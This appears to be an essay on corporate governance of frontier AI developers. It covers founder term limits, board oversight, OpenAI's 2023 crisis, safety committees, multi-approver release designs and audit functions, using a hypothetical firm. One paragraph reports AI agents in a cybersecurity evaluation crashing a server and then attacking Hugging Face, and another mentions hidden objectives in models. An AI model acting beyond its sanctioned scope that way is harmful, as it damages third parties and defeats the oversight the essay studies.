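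As a safety measure, an age limit of 65 is too low if the aim is to catch illness. Agarwal and colleagues cite figures showing that fewer than 1% of people in their early sixties have dementia, so the rule would remove many healthy leaders for each impaired one. It would also have no effect for a long time, since Elon Musk turns 65 in 2036, Demis Hassabis in 2041, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek between 2048 and 2050. An age limit of 75 would target dementia better but take effect even later. It is worth adopting now mainly because no leader it would affect is close to 75, so none has much reason to resist.

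### Votes that expire

Term limits and age limits don't reduce a founder's voting power. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that a founder's extra votes should end after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected with the founder vote to extend them. They accept that a founder may be the best person to run a young company, but that advantage tends to shrink as the business changes and the founder ages. They cite Sumner Redstone as one example of the serious harm that can follow.

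They also explain why a founder won't give up control voluntarily when it starts to do harm. Suppose her control reduces the company's value by *L*, that she owns a fraction *α* of it, and that control is worth *B* to her personally. She bears only *αL* of the loss, so she does better by keeping control whenever

*αL* < *B*

If a founder owns 10% of a company and her control costs it $20 billion, her share of the loss is $2 billion. She will keep control if being in charge is worth $3 billion to her, even though the other shareholders lose $18 billion. The smaller her stake, the more likely this becomes. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, which reduces their financial motive to misuse control but also reduces what they would lose by keeping it too long. If a company's mistakes harm the public, neither the founder nor the investors bear all of the harm.

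In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2018) tested the claim about age by matching American companies that had unequal votes with similar ones that had a single class of share. The companies with unequal votes were worth more on average when they first sold shares to the public, but within six to nine years that premium tended to turn into a discount. The pattern fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument, but these are averages, and some founders remain valuable for much longer. As with other financial evidence, the discount could also reflect a founder's restraint.

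Bebchuk and Kastiel's renewal vote would also need changing at an AI developer. Outside shareholders would decide whether a founder kept control, and she could lose it for being more careful than they wanted. A body with no financial stake, such as Anthropic's trust, would be a better judge if the founder hadn't chosen its members.

Fisch and Solomon (2019), in *The Problem of Sunsets*, object to fixed dates because any number of years is arbitrary and a founder who is about to lose control may sell the company or take big risks. They prefer sunset provisions that depend on an event, such as the founder's death or departure. Such provisions avoid the rush before a deadline but do nothing about a founder who stays and gets worse. Anthropic's provision, which depends on how many founders remain, has the same gap.

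### What limits cost

The best evidence on the drawbacks of term limits comes from American state legislatures, because many states adopted term limits in the 1990s and others didn't. Legislatures with term limits seem to lose some expertise. Kousser (2005), in *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism*, found that they produced fewer innovative policies and had less influence over state budgets.

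Power also moved to people whose jobs had no limit. Carey, Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 for *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006). Where term limits applied, party leaders and committee chairs had less influence, and governors and permanent officials had more. At an AI developer, the equivalent of the permanent officials would be the staff who write the risk reports. Giving them more influence need not be bad, since Naval Reactors relies on staff who have been there much longer than their director. But it is dangerous if a new approver can't tell when the staff are wrong.

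People may also work less hard when they can't be reappointed. Fouirnaies and Hall (2022), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, followed about 6,000 legislators in states with term limits. Once the legislators couldn't run again, they sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes, but their political positions hardly changed. If the same is true of someone who approves AI models, she is more likely in her last year to skim the test report than to change her mind about acceptable risk.

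These comparisons are loose because a term limit for a whole legislature removes many experienced people at once, while a limit on one post removes only one. A board can also question a chief executive every month, whereas voters can punish a lazy legislator only at an election.

Evidence from legislatures is less useful for judging the risk that a successor will care less about safety. Suppose each new leader has a 10% chance of being careless. Over forty years, the chance of getting at least one careless leader is 41% with five leaders who serve eight years each, and 19% with two who serve twenty years each. But a careless leader stays for eight years in the first case and twenty in the second, so the average time under careless leadership is four years in both. A term limit therefore makes a careless leader more likely but shortens that leader's tenure. It is less useful when the company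 already has a leader it knows to be careful, because it replaces her sooner with somebody unknown. It is also less useful if one careless release could do irreversible harm in a leader's first year.

### Three designs for an AI developer

Suppose Okell is Tarn's chief executive and holds most of its votes. Tarn's lawyers could put a limit on her post, her votes or her final say over safety.

An eight-year limit on the post would have removed Okell long before she approved a dangerous model in twenty minutes. But she could still have used her votes to choose the directors, and through them a chief executive who did what she wanted. Vladimir Putin did something similar in 2008, when Russia's constitution barred him from a third consecutive term as president. He became prime minister under an ally and returned to the presidency four years later. The limit would also force out a founder who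 was still the company's best defence against commercial pressure.

If Okell's extra votes expired after ten years instead, she could stay as long as the board wanted her. This would prevent a repeat of Redstone's last years and stop Okell's heirs from inheriting control. It wouldn't necessarily have prevented the twenty-minute approval, because Tarn's directors had no idea anything was wrong. Once the votes expired, investors would choose the directors, so a later board might remove a founder for refusing to release a profitable model.

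The third design lets Okell keep her post and votes but gives the final say over safety to a separate approver, who serves one eight-year term. This is closest to the Navy's arrangement. A deputy would train beside the approver for the last two years of the term. Okell would still set Tarn's priorities, so the company would keep most of what made her valuable.

The approver needs protection, or Okell could dismiss her the first time she blocked a release. Executive Order 12344 requires two secretaries to agree before a director's term ends early. Tarn could similarly require both Okell and a majority of the independent directors to agree before the approver is dismissed. This protection is limited because Okell could replace those directors, though she would have to do so publicly.

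| What expires | Sudden loss | Leader decline | Successor with different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post | Not prevented | Prevented, unless she rules through her votes | Made more frequent, but shorter |
| The extra votes | Not prevented | Removable once the board notices it | Not prevented; investors gain influence |
| The final say over safety | Not prevented | Prevented in safety decisions, if the approver is protected | Reduced while the founder stays |

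None of the designs would help if Okell had a stroke tomorrow. Tarn would still need the deputy and the freeze on new releases.

The right design for a company depends on who could undo it. At Meta, Zuckerberg could replace the directors who protected an independent approver, so his votes would have to expire first. Anthropic could adopt the third design more easily, because it already has a Responsible Scaling Officer and a trust that elects most of the board. A single eight-year term for the officer, counted from Jared Kaplan's appointment in October 2024, would end in October 2032. His successor would need to start reading the risk reports with him by about 2030. Amodei would also have to stop approving those reports at some point, or the limit would apply to only one of the two founders who now approve them.

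## Can a board restrain a chief executive on safety?

An independent safety approver at Tarn would keep her job only as long as the directors were willing to stand up to Ruth Okell. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but he had his job back four days later.

### Four days in November 2023

At the time, the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI. Its bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors had left earlier that year, so six remained. Altman and Greg Brockman, the board's chair, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three, all outsiders, were Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Removing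 Altman took four votes, so the outsiders needed Sutskever's.

Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, which covered the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He confided in Toner. He also collected seventy pages of internal messages about Altman and Brockman, which he sent as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, which summarises reporting by The New Yorker. Toner testified that the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, Newsday reported.

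On 17 November all four voted to dismiss Altman. In a statement that day (OpenAI, 2023), the board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and the board predicted a seamless transition. Brockman lost his position as chair and was supposed to stay at the company, but he resigned within hours. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley and other directors then heard that he and Altman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup".

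Murati spent her two days in charge trying to bring Altman back. On 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, after two other candidates had reportedly turned the job down. Shear threatened to resign as well unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

The next day, employees published a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. About 745 of 770 eventually signed it, a slightly later count than Fan and Nguyen's. Sutskever also signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

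OpenAI's employees could leave for Microsoft. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly supported Altman, as Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted. On the day of the letter, Microsoft announced a new research team under Altman and Brockman. Nadella testified in 2026 that he had never demanded Altman's return, but that Microsoft had wanted clarity from the board and had made plans to hire Altman and other staff if needed, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Even without such a demand, an offer to hire the staff put the board under great pressure.

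The two sides reached a deal on 21 November. Altman became chief executive again and Murati returned to her old post. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman and Brockman didn't get their board seats back at first. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, and the new directors promised an independent review, according to messages OpenAI published later that month.

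### What the outside review found

The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that Altman's dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between him and the board and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't obliged them to remove him. They had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The new board expressed full confidence in him, and he rejoined the board.

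This finding doesn't prove that the crisis had nothing to do with safety, though people often cite it that way. Directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether a model is safe. In a 2024 podcast quoted in *Helen Toner, ex-OpenAI board member*, Toner complained that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. She also alleged that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reported McCauley's testimony that the directors had little confidence that they were informed well enough to make decisions.

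Even Murati, who had wanted Altman back, testified that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and that he hadn't tried to deceive the board, ABC7 News reported.

The review has weaknesses. Taylor and Summers, who supervised it, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI never published a full report. Still, WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons for firing Altman, a conclusion that a review designed only to vindicate him would probably have avoided.

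### Why the power to dismiss failed

The directors could choose the chief executive, but they couldn't make employees work for that person. If everyone who signed the letter had left, the company would have had about 25 people. Many employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's money and computing power, and its chief executive supported Altman.

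This gives those who reversed the decision a strong defence. If the directors had held out, many of the same people might have built the same models at Microsoft, where the non-profit would have had no authority. Altman's return at least kept a non-profit in charge. The employees had also seen no evidence against him. *OpenAI*, a commentary on Toner's podcast, argues that the directors had talked for weeks without a leak and could have used the time to prepare clear statements and put executives' complaints on the record. It also reports her view that staff were told to choose between Altman's return, with a board he controlled, and OpenAI's destruction. Someone who shared the directors' doubts might reasonably have signed the letter if those seemed the only options.

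The directors have a good defence too. A board needs to trust its chief executive, and it doesn't have to wait for misconduct before it acts. Warning Altman would have given him more time to organise the resistance that defeated them. Some people who had complained about him feared retaliation, which was a reason not to publish details. Taylor, who replaced Brockman as chair, said the review had found that the old board acted in good faith, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. Experts interviewed for Atkins's *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (2026) blamed the outcome on poor governance more than on bad legal advice.

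In November 2026 Toner said on the podcast Decoder that she would "of course" vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. Asked whether Altman could be trusted, she replied that if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, we are in a bad position, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She wants different structures that involve more people with more points of view. Her argument does not depend on who was right about Altman in 2023.

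### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up a board safety committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. In August, OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, had joined the committee. Altman left it in September, and Kolter became its chair.

The Safety and Security Committee gained firmer legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object as long as OpenAI kept the promises listed in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General, 2025). Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when a model meets the company's own thresholds. A contract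 between the foundation and the company must also give it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

Two other promises by OpenAI go further than most boards' rules. When the company's directors consider safety and security, they may weigh only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, while Anthropic's directors have to balance the two. OpenAI must also lend the foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if they disagree. The attorney general can take a dispute over the agreement to a San Francisco court.

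The committee's independence is less secure than its powers, because most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. A director who halted a release as a committee member would then have to explain the lost revenue to the company. The shared directors must take annual training on their separate duties to the two organisations, but this doesn't remove the conflict. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

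Kolter is the main exception. As chair he cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety. The agreement also required that within a year a second director serve only on the foundation's board. OpenAI hadn't named one by September 2026, and the two directors it added in July sat on both boards, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out.

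Later that month Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the foundation's board and the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to meet OpenAI's promise to Delaware, which calls for two directors outside the company's board, including the chair (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's version of the promise refers to a "current" director, which could be read strictly to mean someone already serving in 2025.

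Christiano has been willing to criticize OpenAI. The day after he joined, he wrote that AI could very soon cause a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. The OpenAI Foundation noted that he also advises the US government and will have to recuse himself from some matters. Since Kolter and Christiano both have technical expertise and neither has a vote on the company's board, the committee depends heavily on them. If both left, the committee would keep its legal powers, but the remaining members might not know when to use them.

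### Has either company's board blocked anything?

OpenAI's committee has delayed models. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had held up other models by asking for more data before the final review. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that a board body at a frontier developer can slow a release without provoking a serious conflict with the chief executive, but it is limited. OpenAI hasn't said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and a delay of a week is very different from one of six months. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it hasn't yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. OpenAI also hasn't said who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so it isn't clear that the committee had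 any part in that decision.

The Hugging Face break-in is a less encouraging case. OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation on 27 June 2026, but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard any of the earlier warnings. The harm came from a model still in testing, so the power to halt a release would not have prevented it. The broader right to approve safety actions might have covered the decision to resume the tests, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines it.

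Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, but there is no public evidence that it can halt a release as OpenAI's can. The board powers in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy belong to the full board. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit rule requiring a decision about a dangerous model to go to the board.

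Neither Anthropic's board nor its committee is publicly known to have blocked a model. Amodei announced the six-week training delay himself. A board that has never refused anything may be weak, or it may have a chief executive who anticipates its objections. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the directors, which gives Amodei some reason to anticipate them. But if the directors mostly hear about releases afterwards, they have few chances to object.

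### What banks learned about risk officers

A committee of part-time directors needs somebody inside the company who can find problems and make managers listen. Banks have tried to meet this need by appointing a *chief risk officer*, who watches for losses that could bankrupt the bank. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) tests whether the officer's standing affects the bank's risk.

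Ellul and Yerramilli collected data on more than 70 large American bank holding companies and scored each on the strength of its risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people, and had high pay relative to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if its board's risk committee met often and included directors with banking experience. The researchers measured *tail risk*, the danger of extreme losses, as a bank's average share return on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 13 days.

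Banks with a higher index before the 2008 financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher index in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis when the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of to the chief executive.

Cautious banks may be more willing to pay a risk officer well, so her pay may reflect the bank's caution rather than cause it. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this, partly by comparing each bank with itself over time, but such methods can't rule it out completely. Their results also help explain how banks with good governance on paper could fail. A bank can easily appoint a risk officer, but paying her nearly as much as the people she may have to overrule suggests that it takes the job seriously.

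The finding partly carries over to AI developers, where a safety chief whom product managers can ignore is as useless as a bank's risk officer in the same position. It carries over less well to judging risk, because a bank's risk officer can estimate the chance of default from millions of past loans, while an AI developer has no comparable record of disasters. Even a very senior officer might therefore misjudge a new model. If Jared Kaplan is still Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the post would score well for status, but he co-founded the company with the chief executive he is supposed to check.

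### What the law requires of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Since 1996, Delaware courts have recognised that directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor a company's main legal risks. Shareholders rarely win such claims, but two cases about product safety have made it harder for directors to plead ignorance.

The first, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report such warnings. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme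 Court decided that this wasn't enough, because the directors themselves had to try to monitor a risk that was "mission critical" for a company that made only food.

One director had spent his career at Blue Bell and owed much of it to the chief executive's family. The court doubted that he could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive, even though he had once voted against him on a question of governance. A court can therefore doubt the independence of a nominally independent director for much the same reason that Coles and colleagues found co-opted directors lenient.

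In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. No board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors had no regular way to hear about safety problems from staff below the top managers. After the first crash, according to the complaint, they treated it largely as a public relations problem. The judge let the main claim against the directors go ahead. They settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety expertise.

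Neither case went to trial, so the courts assumed the shareholders' allegations were true. Still, the comparison with a frontier developer is close, since a company that warns investors about human extinction would struggle to argue that safety isn't mission critical. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, many more people could bring such a claim.

The duty is also easy to satisfy. Directors must make a good-faith effort to obtain information and respond to serious warnings, but they don't have to make the right decision. A committee that met every month, read every report and approved every model would probably be safe from a lawsuit. Courts also usually consider whether directors met the duty only after the damage is done.

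### What a working check needs

The 2023 crisis, the banks and the court cases point to four conditions. No leading developer is publicly known to meet them all.

| Condition | OpenAI in 2023 | OpenAI in late 2026 | Anthropic in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own information | Relied heavily on the chief executive | Committee can ask for data; chair observes company board meetings | Board sees risk reports, usually after the decision |
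| Its own staff | None known | None known | None known |
| A power short of dismissal | No established process known | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Must approve policy changes and some risk reports |
| A ready successor | An interim chief who wanted Altman back | None named publicly | None named publicly |

The committee first needs *information*, because it can't halt a model whose dangers it hasn't heard about. Kolter has the right to see what the company's directors see, which is useful, but he won't see what managers withhold from them, and the 2023 directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. It would be better for safety staff and outside assessors to send their findings directly to the committee at the same time as to the chief executive. Managers could reasonably object that raw findings are full of false alarms, so the committee would also need people who could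 sort through them.

The OpenAI foundation's board needs its own staff to oversee safety at the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He may only have meant that the foundation doesn't do research. Even so, a part-time director who has to vote on a launch days after receiving a 400-page test report needs help from someone whose promotion doesn't depend on that launch. Four or five engineers would be a trivial expense for OpenAI, which has already promised to provide staff without charge.

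A *power short of dismissal* changes how certain directors must be before they act. Suppose Tarn's directors think a reckless release would do *H* dollars' worth of harm, and stopping it would cost *C*. If *p* is the chance that the release is reckless, and stopping it would prevent all the harm, they should act when

*p* > *C* / *H*

If the harm would be $10 billion and dismissing Okell would cost Tarn $5 billion in lost staff and customers, the directors should dismiss Okell only if they are more than 50% sure the harm would occur. If they can instead delay the model for a month at a cost of $200 million, the threshold falls to 2%. Most warnings about a new model will leave them somewhere between 2% and 50% sure. OpenAI's 2023 board used its most drastic remedy, dismissal, while Kolter's committee has apparently managed with less drastic ones. If the chief executive defies a delay, however,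 the directors have to fall back on dismissal, so the power to delay works only while the threat of dismissal is credible.

A board's threat to dismiss a chief executive won't be believable without a ready successor. A succession plan made for illness may even mislead the board, because a deputy who would cover for a sick chief executive may refuse to replace a dismissed one. When Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023, he wrote that his leadership team was clearly ready to run the company without him. He may have been right, but Murati had just spent her time as interim chief executive trying to reinstate him. Directors who want to be able to use their power of dismissal need at least one qualified person who has agreed, before any dispute, to take over against the chief executive's wishes. They also need to know which senior researchers would stay, and to have evidence ready to show staff and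 investors on the first day. In 2023, even the interim chief executive OpenAI's board hired from outside threatened to resign unless he saw evidence for Altman's dismissal.

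## How can safety decisions be shared without blocking every release?

Dismissing a chief executive is a drastic way to stop one release. A company can rely on it less if more than one person must approve a model's release. But each extra approver can also wrongly refuse, so a developer that kept adding them might release almost nothing.

### What a second or third approver adds

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose Ruth Okell, deciding alone at the imaginary developer Tarn, wrongly approves 20% of unsafe models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. Tarn then appoints two more approvers with the same error rates. All three judge independently, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

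If all three must approve a release, an unsafe model goes out only when all of them get it wrong, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But a safe model also needs three approvals, so Tarn wrongly blocks 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of safe models. If two approvals are enough, Tarn approves 10.4% of unsafe models and blocks 2.8% of safe ones, and both error rates are lower than Okell's alone.

The choice between unanimity and majority voting depends on how much harm an unsafe release would do. If one model in ten is unsafe, unanimity would stop about one more unsafe release per 100 models than majority voting, but would also block about 22 more safe models. Unanimity is worthwhile if an unsafe release does more than about 23 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That is very likely for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, and unlikely for one whose worst fault is poor writing.

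These figures get much worse if the approvers think alike. Suppose that half the time all three simply share one judgement, perhaps because they trust the same test team. Under unanimity, the chance of approving an unsafe model is then

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4%

which is thirteen times the rate for independent approvers. Appointing more people of the same kind barely helps.

| Who must agree | Unsafe models approved | Safe models blocked |
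|---|---|---|
| Okell alone | 20% | 10% |
| Two independent approvers, both | 4% | 19% |
| Three independent approvers, any two | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Three independent approvers, all | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Three who share one judgement half the time, all | 10.4% | 18.6% |
| Ten who share one judgement half the time, all | 10.0% | 37.6% |

Two approvers who judge independently would let through fewer unsafe models than ten who often share a judgement, and would block half as many safe ones. At Anthropic, both approvers of risk reports appear to be founders who left OpenAI over the same worries about safety, so adding an outsider would probably help more than adding a third founder.

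No approvers are fully independent, since they all read reports about the same model. But a company can give them different sources of information and different bosses, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

### Taking, checking and auditing risk

Banks and most listed companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups. The people who build and sell the product take risks and manage them day to day. A risk team advises and challenges them. *Internal auditors* are independent of both groups and report to the board, instead of the chief executive, on whether the company's way of managing risk works. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI developers should copy this arrangement, above all the internal auditors.

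The risk team estimates how dangerous a model is, and the auditors tell the directors how far to trust that estimate. Suppose Tarn's risk team reports that a new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster. An auditor might find that nobody had tested for one of the dangerous abilities, or that the engineers who built the model had also scored its tests. She could also sit in on meetings and read the files to see whether staff were following the safety framework or just ticking boxes. Schuett thinks box-ticking is a real danger, because a pause costs so much that everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

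An auditor might also have noticed Okell's decline. No single approval looked wrong, but anyone who went through her last thirty decisions would have seen that she had stopped opening the full test reports.

The evidence that internal audit works comes mostly from finance and fraud. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to employ good auditors. He knew of no frontier developer with an internal audit team, so nobody has been able to measure how one affects AI safety.

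Schuett warns that an audit team can fail because senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them. Few people understand both auditing and AI, and without such people the team will miss the flaws it is meant to find. A developer could therefore replace its dependence on the chief executive's judgement with dependence on the only auditor who can follow the technical work. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing, which would at least give the company more than one person with both skills.

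### The Columbia inquiry and technical authority

Auditors can tell directors that managers are ignoring a safety rule, but they don't write the rule or grant exceptions to it. An inquiry into a space shuttle accident concluded that managers shouldn't write safety rules or grant exceptions to them either.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the shuttle's wing. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that the way NASA was organised had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Over 22 years of flights, managers had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem. They decided this strike was harmless well before engineers began to analyse it, and didn't authorise the pictures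 of the shuttle that the engineers wanted. Okell's thirty warnings, nearly all false alarms, had much the same effect on her.

NASA told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. The investigators found that this wasn't true in practice. NASA's safety staff often accepted serious risks without analysis, and their offices got much of their money from the programmes they were checking. The inquiry into the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger had already called for independent safety oversight. Government auditors reported in 1990 that NASA still didn't have it, and recommended funding all the safety offices from one central budget. NASA hadn't done so by 2003.

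The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and all *waivers*, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a board member, said in a news report by Warwick. Programme managers would keep control of the budget and schedule.

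The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's models included the US Navy's reactor programme and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force before launch and has no stake in the schedule or cost. The board gave a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with these checks, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The checks probably explain only part of that gap, because the rockets and budgets may have differed too.

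At an AI developer, a technical authority would set the capability thresholds and decide on exceptions, and the chief executive would decide what to build and when. If Tarn's sales staff wanted to release a model that had crossed a threshold, because a competitor already sold something similar, they would have to convince the technical authority, who wouldn't be responsible for sales.

NASA's engineers could work out how hard an impact a wing would survive, but nobody yet knows which test results would rule out a hidden objective in a model. An AI developer's technical authority would therefore have far more discretion than NASA's, and whoever led it would become a key person. A new structure also doesn't make up for weak leaders. According to a report on SpaceRef, some reviewers of NASA's return to flight thought leadership failings had made the work slower and more expensive than necessary.

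### An officer who can halt but not release

A few months before the Columbia accident, a task force on the shuttle's future had proposed a simpler system in which NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety group would each hold a "key" to a launch. The safety group could stop any launch by withholding its key, but it couldn't order one. The accident inquiry considered the proposal imperfect but agreed that an independent group should be able to stop a flight.

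At OpenAI, a committee of part-time directors can halt a release. A developer could give the same power to a full-time safety officer, who would see the raw test results as they came in. The officer shouldn't be able to approve a release alone, because then anyone who wanted a model out would need to persuade only one person. If the officer could only halt releases, a weak one who never did so would leave the company no worse off than before, as long as the other approvers didn't become less careful because the officer was there.

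She might halt too many releases, so Tarn could limit how long her halts last. Suppose Okell still decides first, and the officer can then halt any approved release for up to 30 days. Within that time, a committee of independent directors upholds or overrules the halt. Assume that all three have the error rates from the invented example and judge independently.

Okell wrongly approves 20% of unsafe models. The officer misses a fifth of those, or 4% of all unsafe models, and halts the other 16%. The committee wrongly overrules a fifth of her halts, which lets through another 3.2%. Tarn therefore releases 7.2% of unsafe models, compared with 20% under Okell alone. Among safe models, Okell wrongly blocks 10%. The officer wrongly halts another 9%, but the committee reverses most of those halts, leaving 0.9% blocked. Tarn therefore blocks 10.9% of safe models, only slightly more than under Okell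 alone.

So a company can reduce unsafe releases by nearly two-thirds without blocking many more safe ones, if it treats a halt as a reason to review the release again. The benefit shrinks if the officer fears losing her job or if the directors usually side with the chief executive. It also depends on the committee getting new evidence during the 30 days. If the directors just reread the report that convinced Okell, they are likely to repeat her mistake.

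### Rules that bind the next leader

Sharing a decision among several people doesn't help much if a new chief executive can change the rules they apply, and voluntary promises are easy to change. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company hadn't kept the promise.

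Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised the system in October 2024. It later added that the current policy did specify which capabilities would require the fourth level. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the original promise had also included detailed warning tests. The revision may have been sensible, since a policy written in 2023 was bound to contain mistakes, but Anthropic was free to replace its own promise before it became inconvenient.

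Tarn could constrain its leaders more without making its rules permanent. They could tighten the framework at any time, but any loosening would take effect only after 90 days and would never apply to a model already in testing. Piers Lund, Okell's less cautious successor, could still weaken a rule he disagreed with, but he couldn't do it to release a particular model the following week, and the directors and staff would have three months to object. Somebody other than Lund would have to decide whether a change was a loosening, because some changes, such as replacing an old test with a different one, would be hard to classify.

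### What the law requires

California gives these promises some legal force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its strictest rules to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company makes a significant change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Lund couldn't legally ignore Tarn's framework while it was in force, but he could replace it with a weaker one and justify the change up to 30 days later.

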